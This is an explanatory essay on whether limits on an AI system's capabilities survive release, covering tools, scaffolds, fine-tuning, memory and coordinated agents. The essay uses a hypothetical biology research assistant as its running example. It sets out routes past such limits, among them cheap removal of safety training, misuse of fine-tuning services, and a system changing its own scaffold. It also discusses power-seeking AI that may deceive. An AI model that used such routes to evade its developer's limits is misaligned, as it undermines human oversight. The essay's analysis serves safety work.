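# Whether limits on an AI system's capabilities last after release: tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning, memory and self-improvement

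## What is a capability limit, and what can change after release?

A capability limit is a deliberate restriction on what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it is willing to do. Developers impose such limits for safety, reasoning that nobody can misuse an ability the system lacks. A developer may train a system for one narrow job, remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, or keep it off the internet. After release, the developer may update the system, customers may connect it to other software, outsiders may retrain it, and the system may take in new material as it works. These changes may give it abilities it lacked at release.

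A hypothetical company sells university biology laboratories a research assistant that reads papers, proposes experiments and checks statistics. The company releases it without web access or memory between sessions, and has removed its knowledge of one hazardous field, the engineering of more transmissible viruses. Whether these limits last depends on how the system's parts fit together and who can access each part.

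### Models, weights and systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the finished weights determine how the model responds to any input.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model. Its best-known form is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning needs much less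 computing than pretraining, so people other than the original developer can afford it.

The model is only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, manages the text it receives and runs it in a loop. The research assistant's knowledge of biology is in the model's weights. It lacks a browser and a notebook because its scaffold doesn't provide them, and a programmer can add either without changing the weights.

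Developers also choose how to release a model. Through an application programming interface (API), users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back without receiving the weights, and the developer can switch off the API. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It warns that people can modify open-weight models in any way they like and that the spread of copies cannot be reversed.

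Outsiders can sometimes modify a model that they can reach only through an API, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a modified copy of the model on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. Open weights make the same operation far cheaper and irreversible.

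### Unable or unwilling

If the research assistant gives no useful answer when asked how to make a virus more transmissible, that alone does not show whether its developer limited its capabilities. Its weights may lack the knowledge, or they may contain it and the developer may have trained the model to decline such questions. The second case is a refusal, which is easy to remove because the model does not have to be taught the subject. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

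A filter is a separate program that screens the user's prompts and the model's answers, and it works only while the developer runs the system. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass it. Unlike a refusal or a filter, a capability limit is supposed to hold even when the system is fully willing to help and the user is determined.

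### Why limit capability at all

An earlier version of the idea appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divided the methods for controlling an advanced AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. Among the limits he listed "stunting": running the AI on slow hardware, cutting its memory, or restricting the data it can process. According to a summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, too much stunting leaves the AI as just another dumb piece of software, while too little lets it overcome its handicaps. Restricting its data is also difficult because people are poor judges of what a narrow dataset implies. An AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add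 that stunting seems to stall a superintelligence without offering a way to use it safely.

Bostrom had in mind a machine far beyond human ability. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered a wider range of systems. He is concerned with power-seeking, in which an AI system gains or keeps influence that its designers did not intend it to have. Most alignment research tries to prevent this by controlling the system's objectives, but Carlsmith argues that controlling its capabilities can also help. People can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system. Such a system would also have a harder time getting, keeping and using power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people than to deceive them.

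Because a system's capabilities affect its incentives, a limit can improve the behaviour of a system with bad objectives without fixing those objectives. The behaviour can then change when the limit no longer holds. Carlsmith gives the example of a man called Bob, who becomes more likely to consider plans that involve hacking bank accounts once he has learned how to hack them. This matters little for a research assistant that only answers questions, because the danger there comes mostly from the person asking. In that case, a limit helps by reducing what the person can get from the system.

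Carlsmith divides the control of capabilities into specialization, preventing problematic improvements, and scaling.

**Specialization** means building systems whose competence is as narrow as the job allows. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But a general system copes better when the task changes, and several specialized systems can cost more to create and store and be harder to coordinate. If someone does coordinate them well, together they may act as a general agent anyway. Training methods also favor generality. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, first reached a fairly general level of ability by predicting text, and fine-tuning for particular tasks such as coding came afterwards. A narrow system can also be dangerous,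 since one skilled only in science could design a novel virus. The research assistant's one permitted specialty is closely related to the hazard, so its developer needed a second limit on top of the narrow training.

**Preventing problematic improvements** depends on distinguishing what a system receives from what people do to it. Carlsmith defines inputs as information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Some inputs may leave the system more capable. This seems easier to prevent if the weights, the numbers that govern the system's responses, stay fixed. But people may want systems that learn on the job and remember earlier events, and it could be hard to predict what such systems will become able to do.

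Carlsmith compares changing a model's weights directly to brain surgery, which a soldier's loyalty need not withstand. His definition of an aligned system therefore doesn't cover retraining and scaling by designers, which he treats as a separate problem they still have to solve. If a laboratory uploads forty virology papers to the research assistant, the papers are inputs, whereas fine-tuning the next version on a virology textbook changes the weights. Freezing the weights rules out the fine-tuning, but the model can still use the papers because drawing on text it is given doesn't require any change to the weights. With open weights, a stranger can also do the fine-tuning, so a task that Carlsmith describes mainly as one for designers can happen without any designer supervising it.

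Carlsmith sees **scaling** as the general weakness of the approach. Developers have strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable, and a safety method that works only below a certain level of ability will stop working once systems pass that level. Developers could use limited systems to work out safety methods for stronger ones, but Carlsmith warns that this might not work. The limited systems may have no adequate plan, so developers build a more capable system to ask, and may repeat this until they reach the limit of what they can control.

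Carlsmith's later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* puts the objection more sharply. A superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a method for making one safe cannot include a limit that prevents this. Carlsmith still thinks such limits matter a lot for weaker systems, because the most plausible plans he sees for handling superintelligence rely heavily on work done by those systems.

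### Elicitation and acquisition

Suppose that six months after release, someone gets the research assistant to produce a working plan in the forbidden field. Either the ability was already in the weights and someone found a way to bring it out (elicitation), or the system gained it through new information, practice or training (acquisition). If it was elicitation, the developer was wrong to think the system lacked the ability at release. If it was acquisition, the limit was real but did not last.

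Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent ability with very little data and computing, whereas teaching a new one requires more information, in a more predictable amount. The two cases can look identical beforehand, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it may both score zero.

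Their paper proposes a way to measure how much a model takes in during fine-tuning. Go through the training examples in order and, before the model learns from each one, record how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. An answer the model expects costs few bits and a surprising one costs many. Add these up over all *n* examples, then subtract what *n* fresh examples would cost the finished model:

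$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one answer, θ is the weights at each step, θ* is the final weights, and L is the average loss on new examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the predictive information that training has moved from the data into the weights. If a broad ability appears after the weights have absorbed very little information, most of that ability was presumably in the weights before training.

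In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask what a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Asking whether it could ever produce a given answer would rule out almost nothing, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Suppose the research assistant writes a correct protocol once in a thousand tries. A user who asks once will almost certainly conclude that it can't. Someone who collects a thousand answers, and can recognise a correct one, has about a 63% chance of getting it, even though the assistant has learned nothing new.

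Training can have the same effect. For training that rewards good answers while penalising departures from the original model, Li and Liu give the odds between two answers *a* and *b*:

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

The training rewards some answers more than others and penalises departures from the original model's probabilities, with β setting the strength of the penalty. If answer *a* starts out 10,000 times rarer than answer *b*, it becomes the more common of the two once its reward exceeds *b*'s by about 9.2 times β, where 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. An ability that was only rare can therefore appear quite suddenly and look new. As the original probability of *a* approaches zero, the reward gap needed grows without bound. The ability then has to come from somewhere else, such as search, tools or new information, and Li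 and Liu call this capability creation.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws the line differently and counts internet access, a command line and agent scaffolds as elicitation techniques. That makes sense for a tester, who wants to know everything people could get out of a model, but it blurs the difference between elicitation and acquisition. A scaffold that makes the research assistant check its own statistics elicits a skill the weights already support. A web page that supplies the missing virology gives the assistant facts the weights do not contain, which is acquisition even though the weights have not changed.

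A model can also hold a fact that it cannot reliably produce. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it was fine-tuned on the catalogue codes for human disease traits, and reports that the strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the pretrained model already held the fact in this form. If a developer removes knowledge of a field incompletely, what remains may therefore help someone else restore it faster.

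### The kinds of limit and the routes past them

Carlsmith would class the missing web connection as part of the system's circumstances, like a factory robot's lack of a way out of the building, rather than as a limit on capability. That is right if "the system" means the model alone. But users deal with the model and its scaffold together, and for that combination a missing browser is a missing ability, which is how the table classes it.

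| Limit | In the research assistant | Routes past it | Who can take them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Practice only on laboratory science | Fine-tuning on other tasks; a scaffold that joins it to other specialized models | Developer; outside party |
| Removed knowledge | Nothing on engineering viruses | Fine-tuning on the missing texts; pasting them into a prompt; finding them by search | Outside party; ordinary user; the system itself, if it can search |
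| Withheld tools | No web access | A new scaffold with a browser; a person who runs the searches and pastes in the results | Developer; outside party; ordinary user |
| No memory | Every session starts blank | A file of notes that the system reads next time | Developer; outside party; ordinary user; the system itself, if it can save files |
| Frozen weights | No learning from use | An update; retraining of a copy | Developer; outside party; the system itself, if it can start training runs |
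| Restricted access | API only | Release, theft or leak of the weights; a fine-tuning service; distillation, which trains another model on its answers | Developer; outside party |
| Any of these | | Changes to the system's own scaffold; help in building a successor without the limit | The system itself, usually with its developer |

"Removed knowledge" covers unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress a subject, and data filtering, which keeps the subject out of pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes training data curation and filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Researchers are also trying to gather selected abilities into separate modules during pretraining so that a developer can withhold those modules at release, but so far they have shown this only at small scale, according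 to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Restricted access mostly protects the other limits. While the company keeps the research assistant behind an API without a fine-tuning service, outsiders can send it text and build software around it, but they cannot change its weights. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can try every route in the table, and the company cannot see them do it. The system itself can take a route only if someone has left it the means, such as a folder it can write to or permission to run code.

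## Does the ability to learn make other limits temporary?

Suppose the company has blocked every way of extending the research assistant's capabilities that it controls. The assistant has no browser, notebook or fine-tuning service, and its weights stay on the company's own machines. A user can still paste in forty pages on a subject that is new to the assistant and ask it to work from them. The company can hardly object, because it sells the assistant as a tool for reading unfamiliar papers.

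That ability is the starting point of an argument that most other limits are temporary:

1. A limit on a skill binds only while the system cannot acquire the skill.
2. A general learner can acquire most skills, given the information, feedback, practice and computing they require.
3. So the limits that last are limits on learning itself, or on what learning needs.

Step 1 is less obvious than it sounds, because "cannot" usually means "cannot with the effort anyone is willing to make". A limit that turns an afternoon's work into a year's still stops most people. Step 1 also leaves out that a system can get around a limit without acquiring the missing skill itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that developing a capability means building something that provides it, and the builder need not change. For example,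 an assistant that is bad at counting cells in photographs could write a program that counts them.

### What a learner is

Step 2 treats learning as an ability separate from the skills it produces. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, bases a definition of intelligence on that separation. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much generalizing the tasks demand. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill on one task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because a developer can produce any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet offers this as a useful definition for research, and says that others may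 be equally valid.

In the formal version, an intelligent system generates a "skill program", such as a network that plays one video game. The program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and some feedback, and the system then updates itself:

$$\text{state}_{t+1} = \text{Update}(\text{situation}_t,\ \text{response}_t,\ \text{feedback}_t,\ \text{state}_t)$$

In Chollet's framework, the learning system produces a final skill program when training ends and has no further role. A developer who wants to limit learning can withhold practice situations, withhold feedback, or remove the update. A language model with frozen weights can still take on a new task from its prompt, whereas Chollet's skill programs adapt only within their own task. In that respect the frozen model still behaves like the learning system, even though freezing its weights looks like removing the update.

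The No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result, shows that no method works best on every problem. Chollet concludes that learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and that people learn some things quickly because they are born with assumptions about objects, numbers and other agents' goals. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

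People do disagree about this, but capability limits don't depend on it much. People have already learned the skills developers most want to withhold, such as engineering viruses or breaking into computers, so a system that can learn what people can learn is general enough for step 2.

Current systems learn quickly in at least some unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of new puzzle games. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

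### Learning Kalamang from a book

An older experiment shows more directly what a frozen model can pick up from text. The Kalamang language has very few speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a language model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark on it, called Machine Translation from One Book. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar textbook, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences paired with English translations. The model reads these in its prompt and then translates new sentences.

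Tanzer and colleagues concluded that models could learn to translate this way, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 used the same test. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, found several weaknesses in this work. The test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each. In Google's evaluation, a person who was not fluent in Kalamang graded both the model's translations and their own. Nobody had checked which part of the book the models were learning from.

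Aycock and colleagues therefore split the book into two parts. One held the example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and the other held the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

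| What the model received | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The whole book roughly tripled the score, and nearly all of that gain came from the examples. The examples alone did as well as the book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but only 0.7 points higher when the researchers laid out the same sentences cleanly with word-by-word glosses. The explanations alone doubled the score, but across all the prompts the score closely followed how many of the test's words the prompt contained, so the model may have learned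 little from the explanations except vocabulary.

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the example sentences, which took one hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini using the whole book, and 28.6 translating into English, which was worse than Gemini's score. A model could therefore gain a similar amount of skill from its prompt or from changes to its weights, and neither method took many resources.

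Even with this help, Gemini was not a good translator of Kalamang. The same model scored about 65 from Nepali into English with no help. The Kalamang test had only 100 sentences, and no fluent speaker judged the results. But it is a fairly clean case of a model acquiring a skill with frozen weights, because the model started with almost none of the skill and gained some after receiving information but no feedback.

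The result also suggests that models learn much more from some kinds of information than from others. If laboratory work is like translation, a folder of worked protocols would help the research assistant more than a textbook chapter of the same length. But it may not be like translation, where a model can do much of the task by matching words. On tasks about grammar itself, such as picking the well-formed one of two sentences, Gemini did best when given the examples plus a standardised list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order. So the 2024 models could use general principles when these came in a convenient form and suited the task.

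Researchers have since tested this kind of learning on a wider range of material. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models 500 documents containing knowledge that was not in their training, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. At the benchmark's release in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. This is an early result, and developers have released much stronger models since. *From Context to Skills* (2026) works on the same problem with a method called Ctx2Skill, which turns a long document into written skills and places them in the model's prompt before it attempts a task. These skills are ordinary text, so a system that can save them could reuse them in a later session.

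### Skills that stay expensive

The general-learner argument is weakest where the things a learner needs are themselves hard to get.

Scarce data can limit what a system learns. Only about 3,300 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences exist. When Aycock and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model 400 more of them, its scores rose by 4 to 8 points. More computing could not have produced those sentences, because someone had to collect them from speakers. Carlsmith suggests that for some tasks, such as designing a good railway system or being an effective chief executive, data may be too hard to get or to learn from directly. He adds that general training followed by fine-tuning might be the only way to automate such tasks. If so, scarce data limits a narrow system more than a general one, which can apply what it learned elsewhere.

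**Slow feedback.** In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before finishing a level, so a learning system rewarded only at the end has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers made progress by also rewarding the system for finding things it could not predict. Carlsmith uses the example to warn that when the real goal gives slow feedback, training favors a system that pursues a substitute with quicker feedback. A developer who speeds up learning by rewarding the substitute can end up with a system whose goal is the substitute. For a business strategy or a new vaccine, which may take years to evaluate, there may be no good substitute to reward.

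**Physical practice.** Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Drexler thinks that open-ended, human-like training is arguably necessary for adaptable physical skills. The research assistant could read all the literature on growing cells and still be unable to tell when a culture is going wrong. It may not need that skill if a trained person at the bench follows its instructions and types in the results. A lack of physical skill limits the assistant much more when it works alone than when it works with a willing biologist.

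The time and resources needed to learn a skill limit AI systems less than they seem to, because each system doesn't have to learn the skill separately. Drexler notes that a person learns from one life's experience and passes it on by teaching, whereas an AI developer can pool the experience of many copies running in parallel and distribute the result as a download. Everyone who gets the updated weights can then have a skill that took years of practice to acquire, with little further effort.

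### The case for specialized services

Drexler's report makes the fullest case against treating a general learner as the natural end point of AI. Drexler can accept that lasting limits are limits on learning. He claims that developers can limit learning without losing much, because a system can be competent without still being able to learn. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. This separation is routine in software, where each released version can stay fixed.

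In this model, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, the economy relies on many systems, each with a bounded job such as translating, designing aircraft or proving theorems. When somebody needs a new ability, separate development services build, test and release it as a new product. Generality comes from all the services together, including the service of creating new ones. No single job requires every ability, so Drexler sees no strong practical reason to put them all in one self-improving agent.

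The arrangement also gives developers several ways to restrict learning. They can limit the information a system receives, train it on a focused curriculum, or compress it into a smaller model with less room for knowledge. They can also restart it from a saved state after each job, so that it keeps nothing. For the research assistant, a request to add virology would then be treated as an order for a new product, which somebody has to approve.

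Economic arguments also support Drexler's view. Carlsmith observes that the camera and flashlight in a phone are worse than the best separate ones, since a device with one function can be better at it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* that the most capable general models cost too much for the vast majority of tasks, and that businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with limited energy and computing power does better by concentrating on a few tasks than by trying to do all of them.

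But specialized AI systems can still be general learners. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialized systems, and they propose to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A specialist that did well on that measure could be quickly retrained for a different specialty. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, makes the related point that the most efficient route to widespread automation may be to build general-purpose agents that can learn almost any task, even if they specialize afterwards. The industry has largely taken this route since Drexler wrote, and narrow products are often built on general learners.

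This weakens the separation that Drexler's safety case relies on. A frozen general model can learn from its input, as the Kalamang experiment shows, whereas the kind of fixed translation program he had in mind does not learn biology from the text it translates. Restarting the model after each job stops the learning from accumulating, but the model can still use whatever fits into one session.

Richard Ngo's reply, *Comments on CAIS*, argues that making each service weaker makes it easier to keep safe but harder to combine with others into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo also doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. Writing his reply, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work. If many services need the same underlying faculties, merging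 them saves effort. If the merged system also learns new tasks quickly, it needs less retraining, but it is then no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it. But he disputes that the agents have to come first, or that the rest of the economy needs them.

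### When specialists work together

Even if every product stays narrow, customers will connect them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of agents producing a financial analysis. A coordinating agent sends one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to analyse the trends by running code. The coordinator then writes up the result. None of the agents could do this alone. Tomašev and colleagues call the large-scale version "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears across a network of agents that each lack it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to fully automated corporations, which might have goals different from those of their agents.

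In the financial example, the team already had every skill it needed. Coordination overcomes a limit that depends on keeping skills in separate systems, but it cannot supply knowledge that no member has or can find. Five copies of the research assistant would know no more virology than one copy. If the team also included a cheap search agent, it could find the knowledge that the developer removed from the assistant.

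Coordination is also a skill, and AI systems have not been especially good at it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how workers with complementary skills form teams that outperform any one member. But it also reports that OpenAI researchers running thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still found productive coordination difficult. In training, groups of agents tended to settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour.

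Ngo expects the solution to create a new danger, because an overseer that can combine many services to perform arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. The overseer would then have the generality that developers kept out of each service. Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services. The question would then again be whether such a design can compete.

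Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change. A network could gain general ability gradually as agents join it, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. They propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone. The research assistant's developer could not detect this by testing its own product in isolation before release.

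## How much do tools and scaffolds add to unchanged weights?

Anyone who can send text to the research assistant's model can write a new scaffold that adds the browser and notebook the assistant lacks, without changing the weights the developer tested. Researchers have often measured how much such a change raises scores, and their results range from almost no gain to a score six times higher.

### How a scaffold works

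A language model takes in text and returns text, so by itself it cannot open a web page or run a program. A scaffold, also called a harness, treats some of the model's output as requests and carries them out. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), most agents use a recipe that descends from ReAct, a 2023 design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Suppose a user wants the research assistant to check a published result, and has given it a scaffold that can run code:

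1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the question, a list of tools and instructions for calling them.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a short program that recomputes the paper's statistics.
3. The scaffold runs the program and adds its output to the end of the text.
4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which may correct an error in its program or call another tool.
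5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The text grows with every round, but a model can read only a limited amount at once (its context window). When the window fills, the scaffold can drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary (compaction), or rely on notes the model has written for itself. Many models also write private reasoning before each visible reply, which the scaffold may send back in the next round or discard.

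In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested when losing old text matters. In 200 artificial tasks, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early and needed it many steps later. It got all 200 right when the scaffold kept the full history. When the scaffold dropped old turns and the model could not see the fact again, it got 15 right, about what guessing among the ten options would give. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and got all 200 right, though this took extra work.

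A scaffold can also ask the model for many answers to the same question and select one. It may submit the most common answer, have a second model rate the candidates, or run each candidate program and keep those that pass a test. This could find the research assistant's one correct protocol in a thousand, but only if something in the scaffold can recognise it. A scaffold can also use more computation on a single attempt by letting the model reason longer and take more steps.

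### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. They studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques that raise performance after the initial training, and asked how much more training compute would have had the same effect. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain:

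$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the enhanced score without the enhancement.

AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving programming problems, gives an example in which only the number of attempts changed. A version with 284 million weights that generated a million candidate programs per problem did better than a version with 8.7 billion weights that generated a thousand. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, which was 354 billion for the small model and 1,250 billion for the large one:

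$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{8.7 \times 10^9 \times 1.25 \times 10^{12}}{2.84 \times 10^8 \times 3.54 \times 10^{11}} \approx 108$$

On this test, a thousand times more sampling improved performance as much as over 100 times more training compute. The factor of 100 is a lower bound because the small model outperformed the larger one.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

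| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
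| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

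Most of the enhancements reviewed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. The fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Only a few organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-4, at an estimated $50 million in computing, but many more could afford to enhance one. Some enhancements do change the weights, however, because Toolformer and the data methods fine-tune the model itself. The rating model also needs training.

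These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers introducing new methods, which may have used benchmarks that favored those methods. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came partly from a large model that was undertrained for its size, and newer models gave smaller gains. Some gains were also narrow. Toolformer translated no better than before, despite having a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements applied to the same task yield much less than the product of their separate gains.

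Compute-equivalent gain is also undefined when a tool lets a model do something that no amount of training would, which is the case that matters most for withheld tools. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Boiko and colleagues that connected GPT-4 to the web, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given one instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code to run it. A model without those connections can't do this however much training it gets, so *C′* doesn't exist.

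### ARC-AGI-3: the same weights in different scaffolds

A more direct method is to hold the model fixed, change the scaffold and compare the scores. The most striking results come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most human testers. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. For each level, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the score as

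$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

where the two *a*'s are the numbers of actions the human baseline and the AI system needed. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, built a deliberately plain scaffold called the Standard harness, which has no tools and treats every company's models alike. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly in it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed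 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old turns instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about one-sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them the same way in its products, so the Standard harness had tested Sol in conditions it wasn't trained for.

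OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then found a similar effect itself. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra in both the Standard harness and a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize used a set of games that it doesn't publish and varied how much reasoning the model did before each reply:

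| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
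| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level of effort, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that both scaffolds solved.

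Oddly, the no-reasoning setting scored twice as high as the low-reasoning setting in the Standard column. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

Lencevicius tried to separate the causes by changing one part of the scaffold at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The Standard harness averaged 9 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the average to 63, even though the model still couldn't see its earlier private reasoning. The Standard harness also includes an invitation for the model to write notes for later turns, and removing it cut the score from 63 to 36. The full Provider Adapter, which returns the earlier reasoning to the model but doesn't include the invitation, scored 72.

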